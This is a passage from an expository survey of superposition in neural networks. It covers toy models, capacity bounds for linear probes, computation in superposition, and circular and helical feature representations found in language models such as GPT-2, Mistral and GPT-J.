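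In the pentagon, each feature has two fifths of a dimension. Elhage and colleagues define this share as the squared length of the feature's vector divided by the sum of all the feature vectors' squared projections onto its direction, including its own. In a network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the shares clustered at ½ for opposite pairs, ⅔ for triangles and ¾ for tetrahedra. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) treats the shares as a budget, because their total cannot exceed the number of dimensions. Training adjusts the shares of features that share dimensions until a slight increase would reduce the loss by the same amount whichever of them received it.

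We may learn little about real networks from the neat shapes. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the shapes were partly a quirk of their model. Shi and colleagues note that the model in the capacity paper, which has a different loss, tends to form one large shared block instead.

A network can also compute with superposed features. Elhage and colleagues trained one with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. Each feature needs two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative, so without sharing, 40 neurons could handle only 20 features. When the features were sparse enough, the network handled more by sharing neurons. The researchers suggest that real networks may be noisy simulations of much larger, sparser ones. Sharing also makes a network easier to attack, because an attacker can combine many small changes to other features into a large false signal. In the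 storage model, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed.

### When overlap helps

Features in most of these experiments were independent, but features in real text are correlated. For example, a passage that contains "December" is more likely than most to contain "Christmas". As the last two rows of the table show, when neighbours 0 and 1 are both active, each adds 0.309 to the other's reading. This cancels the amount that the bias subtracts, so both read 1. If a network gives neighbouring directions to features that often occur together, their overlap can therefore improve the reading.

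Elhage and colleagues saw signs of this. Their networks put correlated features at right angles when there was room and close together otherwise. With even less room, the features merged into one. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, argue that helpful overlap is a large part of how superposition works on realistic data.

They define a set of features as being in superposition when each feature's direction overlaps with that of at least one other feature in the set and some decoder can recover every feature's value to within a chosen tolerance. A feature is in linear superposition if a linear decoder can recover its value to within that tolerance, and in nonlinear superposition if only a nonlinear decoder can. The pentagon's features are in nonlinear superposition when they are rare and independent.

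A linear decoder can be enough when features are correlated. Suppose two features always have the same value, and the network stores both along the same direction with a length of 0.707. Each feature contributes half of its own reading, because 0.707² is 0.5, and its partner supplies the other half, so neither needs a filter. More generally, if n features vary in only m independent ways, m dimensions can hold all the information, and interference supplies whatever is missing from each reading.

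The linear solution also needs smaller weights. Its squared weights add up to only m, while storing features in superposition as vectors of length one gives a total of about the number of features. Many training setups include weight decay, which penalises large weights and so favours the linear solution.

Prieto and colleagues tested the idea on text from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each stretch of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, they recorded which of the 10,000 most frequent words appeared, excluding common ones such as prepositions, as a list of ones and zeros. They then trained the same kind of ReLU network that Elhage and colleagues used to compress and rebuild these lists. The features had the correlations found in real text, and the researchers still knew exactly what each feature was.

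The network stored the months of the year in linear superposition. A linear decoder explained 98% of their variance, although no month's direction was orthogonal to all the others. The directions formed a circle because January appears more often with February and December than with August. The direction for "Christmas" lay near those of the months it appears with, so "December" helped to reconstruct it, while a text that named all twelve months produced almost no false signal for "Christmas". This network does no arithmetic with months, so a circle of month directions does not by itself show that a model computes with the circle.

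The network used both mechanisms for some words. "Beatles" was too rare to get a direction nearly to itself, and the network could hardly rebuild it when it was the only active word. In real passages, band members' names and other related words raised the reading for "Beatles". This context improved the result in 81% of the test passages that contained the word. When the related words appeared without "Beatles", the bias and ReLU suppressed the false signal.

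In a network with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues counted 522 words, the most frequent ones, in linear superposition and 4,073 in nonlinear superposition. The threshold for counting a word was lenient, at about half of its variance, but most of the stored words still needed a nonlinear readout. The balance between linear and nonlinear superposition also depends on the training setup. Clusters of related words were clear at 200 dimensions and weaker at 800, but adding weight decay brought them back.

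These networks only compress and rebuild lists of words, whereas a language model has to predict what comes next. But the result does explain why related features in language models tend to cluster together, when the basic toy model would spread them apart.

### From partial to full representation

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) asked in *Emergent Phases of Superposition* which features a network keeps when it has thousands of features but only hundreds of dimensions. They used the toy model with 10,000 equally important and equally frequent features, about 50 of which were active on each input.

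At small widths, the trained networks split these identical features into one group with vectors of roughly full length and another with vectors close to zero. The researchers call this partial representation. As they increased the width, the first group grew until it included every feature, which they call full representation. Even the narrow networks represented more features than they had dimensions, so superposition occurred in both partial and full representation.

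The reason is a trade-off. Leaving a feature out costs a fixed amount that does not depend on the width. Including it exposes its reading to interference from the other active features, and this interference falls as the width grows. The two costs are about equal at the critical width

m* ≈ constant × E log(n/E)

where n is the number of features and E is the average number active at once. For 10,000 features with 50 active, E log(n/E) comes to about 265. (The same expression appears in theorems about recovering sparse signals, a subject for the next section.)

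Far below the critical width, the loss is roughly proportional to E and hardly depends on the width, because most of it comes from missing features. Well above it, the loss is approximately proportional to

(E²/mn) log(n/E)

so doubling the width halves the loss, while doubling the number of active features nearly quadruples it. When some features are more frequent than others, the network adds the rarest ones last, and it takes a larger width to fit them all in. The loss is nevertheless lower, because frequent features get more of the space.

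The theory models interference as random noise and barely covers correlated features. If related features can support one another, as Prieto and colleagues describe, a real network may need less width than the formula gives. Guo and colleagues do cite a result from language models that fits the theory. Other researchers trained narrow models to imitate a larger one and found that, below a critical width, the loss levelled off at a floor, which they attributed to missing features.

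### Neurons that respond to several concepts

Researchers suspected superposition in real networks before anyone built the toy model, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. One neuron in a vision model responds to both poetry and dice. Neurons in language models are also hard to summarise. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations for GPT-2's 307,000 neurons. Only 5,203 of the explanations, fewer than 2%, captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity.

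If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must be polysemantic, meaning they respond to more than one feature. But neurons can be polysemantic for other reasons. Suppose a layer with two neurons stores two features along perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. Both neurons then respond to both features, even though the features don't interfere with each other.

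Another example in the essay is a network that multiplies two numbers, x and y. ReLU neurons can do this naturally by approximating (x + y)²/4 and (x − y)²/4 and subtracting the second from the first. Some neurons then respond when either number is large, so they seem to mix two concepts, even though the problem has only two dimensions and needs no superposition. A neuron may also seem to mix concepts when it tracks a single concept that the researcher doesn't recognise. For example, someone who hasn't studied thermodynamics might think an entropy neuron responds to two unrelated things, heat and the mixing of gases.

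Chance can also produce polysemantic neurons. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes a proof by Lecomte and colleagues that random starting weights can cause one neuron to represent several features even when there are more neurons than features. Training does not always separate these features.

The essay concludes that superposition probably causes a substantial share of the polysemantic neurons in real models. Work by Gurnee and colleagues on the Pythia language models gives this some support. They found that small combinations of polysemantic neurons could pick out concepts cleanly, as we would expect if features were directions spread over several neurons. Early layers appeared to rely on superposition the most, while middle layers had some neurons dedicated to a single high-level feature. However, the perpendicular features at 45 degrees would pass the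 same test, so researchers also have to show that the features outnumber the dimensions to establish superposition.

### Evidence from language models

Sparse autoencoders seem to provide that count, since Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary had far more features than any residual stream has dimensions. *Representational Capacity* (2026) treats such results as direct evidence of superposition.

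The argument is weaker than it looks, because the researcher chooses the size of the dictionary. Finding more dictionary vectors than dimensions shows only that the autoencoder is in superposition, which is by design. The model may have fewer features, which the autoencoder has split into several versions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that these methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition, and calls superposition in large language models "a hypothesis, not an established fact". More worryingly, Shi and colleagues mention that autoencoders whose directions had to stay close to their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

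*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) cites earlier work on word vectors, in which the vector for an ambiguous word was close to a weighted sum of vectors for its meanings. For example, the vector for "tie" included one component close to words for clothing and another close to words for competition records. This supports the idea that meanings combine by addition, but we can't infer from a handful of meanings per word how many a model stores altogether.

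A language model's last step uses a known number of output vectors, one for each token in its vocabulary. There are often more than 50,000 of these vectors in at most a few thousand dimensions, so they must overlap. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used this fact to test whether superposition could explain why larger models make better predictions.

They started from a toy model in which some features were more frequent than others, and used weight decay to control how many features the network represented. Under what they call weak superposition, the network represented only the most frequent features. Its loss came from the features it left out, so how fast the loss fell with width depended on how frequent those features were. Under strong superposition, the network represented every feature, and its loss came from interference between them.

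Strong superposition leads to a simple prediction. If n vectors of length one are spread as evenly as possible in m dimensions, the average squared dot product between two of them is

(n − m) / (m(n − 1))

This is 3/8 for the pentagon and close to 1/m when n is much larger than m. Errors from interference grow with the squared overlap, so the loss should also fall in proportion to 1/m. The toy model's loss did so for a wide range of feature frequencies.

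Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with between about 100 million and 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap between output vectors roughly followed 1/m. For the loss they fitted

loss = C/mᵃ + constant

where the constant stands for what no increase in size could remove, such as the unpredictability of language itself. They found an exponent a of 0.91 ± 0.04, against a prediction of 1. For Chinchilla, a family of models that Google DeepMind trained to study the effects of size, they inferred 0.88 ± 0.06 from published results.

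These exponents are close to the prediction, though the first is below 1 by more than twice its stated uncertainty. The overlaps are weaker evidence, because randomly chosen directions also have an average squared dot product of 1/m. They show that the output vectors are well spread out, which is compatible with strong superposition but does not require the vectors to be specially arranged.

A larger problem for the link to the loss is that wider models are usually deeper too, and extra layers also reduce the loss. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that in a well-proportioned model the loss due to limited depth should shrink at a similar rate to the loss due to limited width, so the total would still fall roughly as 1/m. That is plausible, but it means the measured exponent can't separate the two effects. Shi and colleagues accept that the fits support a connection between superposition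 and model size, but think the mechanism has yet to be established.

The test also treats tokens as the features. A model needs to tell "Rome" from "Paris" at its output, but this is weak evidence of how its middle layers store that a sentence is sarcastic. A more direct test would vary a model's width while keeping its depth fixed, and measure the interference between features that researchers had first confirmed in its middle layers.

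## How many features can be read out linearly

A model can store a feature as a direction even if every linear probe reads it poorly. *Toy Models of Superposition* treated easy reading as a consequence of linear storage. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) treats linear storage and linear reading as separate claims and works out how many dimensions each one needs.

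### Representation and accessibility

Their setup has m features, of which at most k are active on any one input, and a layer of d neurons. (Here m counts features, whereas in the toy model it counted dimensions.) A list z holds the features' values, each between −1 and 1, and the activation is

f = Az

where the column aᵢ of the matrix A is the representation vector of feature i. This equation is linear representation. Linear accessibility requires in addition that each feature has a probe vector bᵢ, a column of a second matrix B, such that

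|bᵢ · f − zᵢ| < ε

on every allowed input, where ε is the error we are willing to tolerate. The reading again splits into one term per feature: the feature's value times the dot product of bᵢ with its representation vector. Ideally bᵢ · aᵢ would be 1 and all the other dot products zero. With more features than dimensions some interference is unavoidable, but at most k features contribute to it at once.

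Suppose first that any decoding method is allowed. Recovering the features is then a problem in compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing that recovers a long list of mostly zeros from a short list of measurements. Theorems from 2006 show that, for a suitable A, a width d equal to a constant times k log(m/k) is enough to recover z exactly. The same expression appeared in the critical width of Guo and colleagues. The decoding method, basis pursuit, finds the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would have produced the observed activation. This requires solving an optimisation problem for each activation, which a dot product cannot do.

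For linear probes, Garg and colleagues prove that a width of order k² log m is sufficient and a width of order (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary. The table lists the values of the three formulas, with natural logarithms and all constants dropped.

| Features (m) | Active at once (k) | Any decoder, sufficient | Linear, necessary | Linear, sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 115 | 500 | 1,380 |
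| 1,000,000,000 | 10 | 184 | 800 | 2,070 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 216 | 1,440 | 5,530 |

With a million features and ten active at a time, the estimate is about 115 dimensions for nonlinear decoding and about 1,380 for linear decoding. These estimates omit constant factors, since the theorems prove only how the number of dimensions scales. With the constants from the proof of the upper bound included, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.5 takes about 22,000 dimensions.

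The sufficient width grows only logarithmically with the total number of features, so multiplying that number by a thousand raises the sufficient width by half. Doubling the number of active features quadruples that width. Features can therefore be read out linearly even when they far outnumber the dimensions, but not when many are active at once.

### Where the k² comes from

For the upper bound, Garg and colleagues use the same vector to store and read each feature. If all these vectors have length one and no two overlap by more than ε/k, then k active features add at most k × ε/k = ε of false signal to any reading.

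To show that enough such vectors exist, we can set each entry of each vector to 1/√d or −1/√d by tossing a coin. The dot product of two vectors is then an average of d random signs, and the chance that it exceeds ε/k shrinks exponentially as d grows. There are fewer than m² pairs, so once d exceeds about 4(k/ε)² log m, there is a nonzero chance that every pair's dot product is within ε/k, which means a suitable set exists.

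The lower bound is harder to prove because the probe vectors may differ from the representation vectors. Consider the m × m matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the response of probe i to feature j. Its diagonal entries are close to 1. Its rank, the number of linearly independent rows, is at most d because the vectors have d dimensions. Noga Alon proved that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. So if d is too small, some probe must respond by more than ε/k to a feature other than its own.

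One interfering pair does little harm, but the theorem also applies to any large enough group of features. With a million features and k = 10, if d is too small, every group of about 24,400 features contains an interfering pair. These pairs can be represented as a graph in which each feature is a point and a line joins each interfering pair. By Turán's theorem, a graph must have many lines if every large group of its points contains one. Here there are enough lines that some probe responds too strongly to at least 2k other features. At least k of those responses have the same sign, so an input that activates k of these same-sign features together pushes the probe's reading off by more than ε.

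Neurons also add a bias and apply an activation function, but this barely helps. Suppose a neuron's output is positive exactly when a yes-or-no feature is present. The activation function never decreases, so the dot product inside it must be larger on every input with the feature than on any input without it. A threshold on the dot product alone would therefore separate the two cases. Garg and colleagues prove that even the looser requirement of telling present from absent takes a width of order (k²/log k) log(m/k).

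This is compatible with the toy networks, where a ReLU recovered features that linear readouts mostly lost. When only one of the two features stored as h = x₁ − x₂ is on, a cut-off of ½ on h is enough to show whether it is feature 1. The ReLU makes the estimate of x₁ more accurate by turning −1 into 0 when only feature 2 is on, which greatly reduces the average squared error. When both features are on, h is 0 and both the cut-off and the ReLU fail. Shi and colleagues point out that seemingly conflicting bounds often assume different decoders, distributions of feature values or permitted errors.

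### Two vectors for one feature

The guarantee limits the overlap between one feature's probe vector and another feature's representation vector, but it doesn't directly limit the overlap between two representation vectors. Suppose a model stores "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. The probe vectors (1, −1) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "happy" read both features perfectly. For example, a text with 0.6 of "cat" and 0.3 of "happy" has the activation (0.9, 0.3), and the probes return 0.6 and 0.3. A dot product with the representation vector of "cat" returns 0.9 instead, because it includes 0.3 from "happy".

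To steer the model by raising "cat" without changing "happy", we add (1, 0) rather than the probe vector (1, −1), which would also lower "happy" by 1.

Garg and colleagues construct an example in which linear probes work even though the representation vectors are far from perpendicular. They start with nearly perpendicular vectors of length 1, then add the same vector of length 3 to every representation vector and another vector of length 3, nearly perpendicular to the first, to every probe vector. Any two representation vectors then have a cosine of about 0.9, as do any two probe vectors, while each feature's own probe and representation vectors have a cosine of only about 0.1. The required width has a larger constant factor than it does with the original vectors.

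That arrangement is contrived, and it needs long vectors. If all the vectors have lengths close to one and the tolerance is small, each feature's two vectors must nearly coincide and different features must be nearly perpendicular. But in general, a high cosine between two representation vectors does not prove that the features interfere. Researchers have wondered whether a sparse autoencoder's encoder vector or its decoder vector is the feature's true direction. On this account there is no single true direction, because the encoder vector is for reading the feature and the decoder vector is for writing it.

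### Typical inputs

The bounds so far cover the worst combination of features that could be active together. Ten active features may also be too few, since the autoencoders that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had up to 300 active on a typical token. For a million features with 300 active, k² log m is more than 1.2 million, and the necessary width for yes-or-no features is about 128,000, again ignoring constants. Language models are much narrower than that, so if the count of 300 is roughly right, they probably can't guarantee a good linear reading for every possible combination.

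They may not need to. In September 2026, Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, replaced the worst case with a fixed set of active features and feature directions drawn at random. Without noise, all m readings are then within ε, except with probability δ, as long as

d ≥ (2k/ε²) log(2m/δ)

which grows in proportion to k instead of k². In the worst case, k overlaps all have the same sign and their sum grows as k. Overlaps with random signs partly cancel, so their sum typically grows only as √k. For a million features with ten active, a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives about 1,530 dimensions, compared with 22,000 for the worst-case construction at the same tolerance.

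With 300 features active at full strength, the formula gives about 46,000 dimensions, which is more than most models have. However, real features often fire weakly, and interference depends on the sum of their squared strengths, so 300 active features may interfere less than the formula predicts.

The assumption that feature directions are random is weaker. A trained model has one fixed set of directions, and the text determines which features occur together. In the networks of Prieto and colleagues, related features had partly aligned directions, which improved each other's readings. Vompa notes that this alignment doesn't help with unusual combinations like "Christmas in July", which a model should also be able to represent.

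Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, measured how much learned directions differ from random ones. They assign each feature a share h of the dimensions, and the shares add up to d. Even the best linear probe for a feature, scaled so that it reads the feature itself as 1, picks up squared interference that totals

1/h − 1

over all other features. In the pentagon each feature has two fifths of a dimension, and the total is 1.5. The average over all features is lowest when the shares are equal. Random directions came within 0.05% of this minimum, so being close to it is no sign that training found a clever arrangement.

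The researchers then examined 40 published matrices, 24 of them decoders of sparse autoencoders. All were 0.6% to 20% above the minimum, further than random directions were. Each also reached the point where at least one feature could not be read reliably by any linear rule with 4 to 40 fewer active features than a random set of the same shape. Autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised copy of a model stayed close to the minimum, so the uneven shares seem to come from what the model learned. This too is a worst-case result, and the dictionaries may not match the model's own features, but it suggests that random directions are a somewhat optimistic stand-in for learned ones.

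### Estimates for real models

*Representational Capacity* (June 2026) estimates how many nearly perpendicular directions real language models have room for. It first estimates how much overlap between directions is tolerable in a model, setting the threshold at the mean cosine between the model's token embeddings (the vectors with which tokens enter the network) plus two standard deviations. It then estimates the number of directions with a formula fitted to sets of vectors that an optimiser had spread as far apart as it could.

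For Llama 2 7B, with 4,096 dimensions, the threshold is 0.0645 and the estimate is about 40 million directions. A formula fitted to random vectors gives only 277, fewer than the model's 32,000 tokens. The paper concludes that training packs directions far more efficiently than chance does. The comparison does not support this conclusion, because both formulas count sets in which no pair exceeds the threshold, while the threshold is defined so that some of the model's token pairs do exceed it.

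The estimates are also extremely sensitive to the threshold. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B both have 8,192 dimensions, but Llama 2's threshold of 0.0996 gives an estimate of 8 quadrillion features, while Llama 3.1's threshold of 0.0441 gives 44 million. The paper calls the absolute values unreliable and recommends using them only to compare models. It also warns that they describe how many features could fit, not how many a model has learned, and that features may not follow the geometry of token embeddings.

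Although there is room for 40 million directions, linear probes may not be able to read 40 million features. If overlaps can be as large as 0.0645, the simple worst-case argument guarantees a reading within 0.5 of the true value only when at most seven features are active at once.

### Computing with stored features

Even if every feature were linearly accessible, the number of neurons in the next layer would limit how many features it could read at once. A probe can read any one of a million features, but a feed-forward layer in a model with 4,096 dimensions typically has about 16,000 neurons, so it can compute about 16,000 dot products at once. Garg and colleagues infer that layers must do more than extract features one by one.

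The main task in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) is to take m yes-or-no features and compute, for every pair, whether both are present. With one neuron per pair, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), 1,000 features would require 499,500 neurons. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues instead use each neuron for many pairs. They connect it to a random subset of the features and give it a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two features in its subset are active. The average output of the neurons whose subsets contain both A and B then indicates whether both are present. Some of these neurons also fire when A and B are not both present, for example when A is active along with a third feature, but the error in the average is small when few features are active.

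When the inputs are themselves in superposition, the number of neurons grows roughly as m^(2/3), where m is the number of features, compared with m² for the obvious solution. This estimate leaves out powers of log m, so the number of neurons is smaller only when m is very large. In the simplest version of the proof, where the inputs are not in superposition, the width is of order (log m)⁸. For 1,000 features, that is about five million, ten times the number of feature pairs.

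The construction also needs accurate readings as input. If a cut-off separates two features by only a tiny margin, the next layer may be unable to compute whether both are present. Errors would build up from layer to layer, so Hänni and colleagues insert extra layers that reduce the interference. With these layers, a deep network of width d can imitate a sparse logical circuit of width about d^1.5.

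Hänni and colleagues also prove that a linear probe can read the answers for all the pairs from a wide enough layer with random, untrained weights. This is another reason not to treat a successful probe as proof that the model uses what the probe detects.

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved a limit on how many new features a layer can compute through such sharing. They consider a network that, with suitable weights, must be able to compute any list of M pairs of input features. Different lists need different weights, so the weights must have at least as many possible settings as there are lists, which takes on the order of M log M bits. A layer of n neurons with n inputs has n² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the layer can compute at most on the order of n²/log n new features, or about two million for 4,096 neurons,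 ignoring the constant factor. The number of features such a layer could store without computing them grows exponentially with n.

The limit holds even if the network makes mistakes on some inputs, and even if it only has to reorder its existing features. Hänni and colleagues describe a network that produces far more than n² answers, which is consistent with this limit. Their network performs a single fixed task, so its weights don't have to record which pairs were chosen, and its answers only have to be readable by a probe.

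Adler and Shavit also give a construction that nearly reaches their limit. In the basic version, each output gets a random set of neurons that overlaps with the sets of other outputs. The network sends both of the output's inputs to that set, where a bias of −1 cancels the signal unless both are active. A later step averages over the set and removes the remaining noise. The required network size grows exponentially with the number of active features, so the construction suits only very sparse inputs. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) report finding this kind of coding in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, in small networks trained in the ordinary way on logical tasks.

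Other evidence that training produces such solutions is less certain. Braun and colleagues trained a network that seemed to compute the ReLU of 100 features with 50 neurons. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) traced this apparent success to a quirk of the training targets, each of which included a small amount of the other inputs. When they removed this mixing, the network did no better than one that computes 50 of the functions and ignores the other 50.

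Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, also removed the mixing and changed the training objective from the squared error to the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily. The network then learned all 100 functions about equally well, with a loss about 26 times lower than the best solution without superposition. Each feature activated its own combination of five to seven neurons, and each neuron responded to ten to twelve features. When the researchers moved one feature's activity onto the neurons of a second feature that used the same number of neurons, the network's strongest output was always the one for the second feature.

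When trained on squared error, the same network again computed half the functions and none of the rest. Borobia and colleagues found a similar split across 400 small networks. Networks trained on the fourth power of the error supported linear readout of several features at once, but with squared error the guarantee of linear readout failed even with one active feature. Language models are trained on neither objective, so these experiments can't show which way they behave. Hänni and colleagues point to an observation that small changes to an activation in GPT-2 often hardly affect the output, which might mean that later layers remove noise, but they consider this weak evidence.

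## Features that need more than one dimension

The capacity estimates so far treat each feature as a number along one direction. But if a model stored the days of the week in order along a line, Monday and Sunday would be at opposite ends even though they are neighbours. A circle would put every day next to the right neighbours, but it needs two dimensions.

Any two one-dimensional features span a plane, so not every plane holds a two-dimensional feature. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) proposed a test to distinguish two-dimensional features from pairs of one-dimensional ones, and searched language models for features that pass it.

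### When a feature can be split

Engels and colleagues define a feature as a function that assigns a vector to every input on which the feature is active. These vectors form a cloud of points. The feature is reducible if the cloud can be rotated and shifted so that its coordinates split into two groups, a and b, that make the feature either separable or a mixture. It is separable if a and b are statistically independent. It is a mixture if b is zero for part of the cloud and nonzero for the rest, as happens when a and b are never active together. If no rotation and shift achieves either, the feature is irreducible, and they count it as truly multidimensional.

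Latitude and longitude together are an example of a separable feature. A model may store both for every place name, but if they are independent, they are two one-dimensional features that happen to occur together. For real places, they are only roughly independent. In the mainland United States, a city as far south as Miami has to be in Florida or southern Texas. Whether location counts as one feature or two therefore depends on which places are in the data.

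The paper's example of a mixture is dog breeds. If each breed has its own axis, a poodle is (1, 0, 0), a beagle is (0, 1, 0) and a boxer is (0, 0, 1). Only one coordinate is active at a time, so the set of points splits into three one-dimensional features.

Days of the week also exclude one another. If a model represented them with seven perpendicular directions, they would be a mixture, like the breeds. The test therefore depends on the shape of the cloud rather than on the concept. On a circle, a day at angle θ has the coordinates (cos θ, sin θ). Over the whole circle, these are uncorrelated but not independent, because when the first is 1 the second must be 0. Rotating the axes doesn't make them independent, since a rotated circle is the same circle.

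A continuous circle isn't a mixture either, because a straight line meets it in at most two points. Seven exact points would strictly count as a mixture, because a line through any two of them contains two sevenths of the data. Real activations scatter around such points, and their coordinates are never perfectly independent, so Engels and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no test with two scores.

The separability index measures how much knowing one coordinate helps predict the other. For a two-dimensional cloud of points, the researchers estimate the mutual information between the coordinates at 1,000 rotations and keep the lowest value. Zero means the feature is separable. The ε-mixture index is the largest share of points that fits inside a narrow straight band. With ε at 0.1, each edge of the band is a tenth as far from the centre line as the points typically are. In tests on artificial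 data, the band containing the most points held 64% of a mixture and 18% of an irreducible feature. A good candidate for an irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index, but neither index has a natural cut-off.

### Subspaces in superposition

Superposition needs only a small change to allow for such features. Engels and colleagues write the activation as

activation = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + V₃f₃ + …

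where each fᵢ is now a short list of numbers, such as (cos θ, sin θ), and the columns of the matrix Vᵢ span the feature's subspace. As before, there are far more features than dimensions and few are active at once. The subspaces must be nearly perpendicular, meaning that no unit vector in one has a dot product larger than some small δ with any unit vector in another.

The formula with only one-dimensional features can still describe a circle by using one feature for each coordinate. The version that allows multidimensional features also makes a claim about which directions belong together.

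The number of subspaces that fit still grows exponentially with the width of the model. Engels and colleagues prove a lower bound on this number in which the exponent is inversely proportional to the square of the features' dimension, so for planes it is about a quarter of its value for lines. If the true number is close to this bound, extra dimensions greatly reduce how many features fit, and training should favour features that use few dimensions. The upper bound they prove is far higher, so the actual reduction is unknown.

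### Finding the circles

Each entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary is a single vector, so no one entry can represent a plane. With only two vectors for the weekday plane, both would have to be active for almost every day. The sparsity penalty instead favours many vectors spread around the circle, with only a few active for any one day. Neighbouring vectors then point in similar directions, so Engels and colleagues looked for these sets by grouping dictionary vectors by cosine similarity. They rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and plotted the principal components of the result.

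In layer 7 of GPT-2, researchers sorted about 25,000 dictionary vectors into 1,000 clusters and inspected roughly half of the clusters. Three showed days of the week, months of the year and years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a rough circle. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, they inspected about 2,000 clusters and found the days and months again, but no other clear example. On Mistral's circles, "winter" also fell between December and January, and "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday.

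Engels and colleagues then ranked all 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by a combination of the two indices. Days came 9th, months 28th and years 15th. Combining the indices differently left days and years at about the same ranks but moved months down to 105th. The indices are therefore useful for choosing which clusters to examine, but they don't show how common multidimensional features are. The researchers don't know whether they failed to understand other high-scoring clusters, whether their clustering missed some features, or whether few such features exist.

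### Editing the day of the week

To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". The table shows how many answers each model got right.

| Model | Weekdays (out of 49) | Months (out of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Random guessing would get about 7 weekday problems and 12 month problems right, and GPT-2 does about as well, so it has the circles but can't do the arithmetic. The researchers tested whether the other two models rely on their circles for the arithmetic.

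They recorded the activations at the token for the starting day and kept the five principal components. On these they trained a circular probe, a linear map that sends each activation as close as possible to its day's point on a circle:

(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

where α numbers the days from 0 to 6. To change Monday to Thursday, they moved the activation to Thursday's point in the plane and set all its other dimensions to their average over the prompts. If the model reads the day from the circle, its answer to "Two days from Monday is" should change from Wednesday to Saturday.

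In early layers, this edit worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation with one from a Thursday prompt. It usually worked better than replacing all five principal components. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where attention copies the day to the final token, so later changes at the original token have little effect.

Two numbers are therefore enough to determine which day the model starts from. The researchers set the other dimensions to their average to remove any second copy of the day, which could have overridden the edit, so the experiment doesn't show that the model normally gets the day only from those two numbers.

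The edit also doesn't establish that the model uses the circle's continuous shape, because seven points in a plane could serve as seven labels. Engels and colleagues therefore moved the activation to points all over the plane, including ones that no weekday occupies. In layer 5 of Mistral, the answer depended on the angle, as it should if the angle encodes the day. Later work tests this more directly. Engels and colleagues also found that "very early on Monday" lay towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday. Olah had suggested in the Anthropic update that this kind of continuity would be a reason to speak of one multidimensional feature instead of several one-dimensional features that occur together.

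Edits within the plane found by clustering also changed the model's answers. At layer 8 of Mistral, editing with a probe confined to that plane put the new answer's score ahead of the old one's by an average of 2.01, compared with 2.58 for the ordinary circular probe. At layer 6, the same confined probe still gave a lead of 2.32, but the ordinary probe gave none. The autoencoder may have found a plane that the model uses across layers, while the ordinary probe may have fitted details of the layer it was trained on.

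### Numbers on a helix

Numbers have both a size and repeating patterns. The number 27 is close to 28, but it shares its last digit with 37. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for both kinds of structure in three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters as they added numbers from 0 to 99. In one of them, GPT-J, the first principal component rose almost in a straight line with the number, and other components repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. The researchers added a period of 100 and described the activation for a number a as

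helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), …, sin(2πa/100)]

where the list includes a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix C, fitted by linear regression, places these nine values in activation space. The first gives a line and the other eight give four circles, so the shape is a generalised helix. On the circle with period 10, numbers with the same last digit share a point. The circle with period 2 is really just two points, one for even numbers and one for odd, because its sine is zero for every whole number.

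The parts with periods 2 and 5 would be separable on their own by the test of Engels and colleagues, because across the numbers from 0 to 99, whether a number is even is independent of its remainder after division by 5. The circle with period 10 links them, since the last digit determines both.

To test whether the helix affects GPT-J's answers, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a prompt with the wrong first number and replaced the activation at that number with the fitted helix point for the correct one. The table shows how much this raised the correct answer's score at the best layer, compared with patching in the real activation, its first nine principal components, or a nine-term polynomial fit.

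| Task | Real activation | Principal components | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
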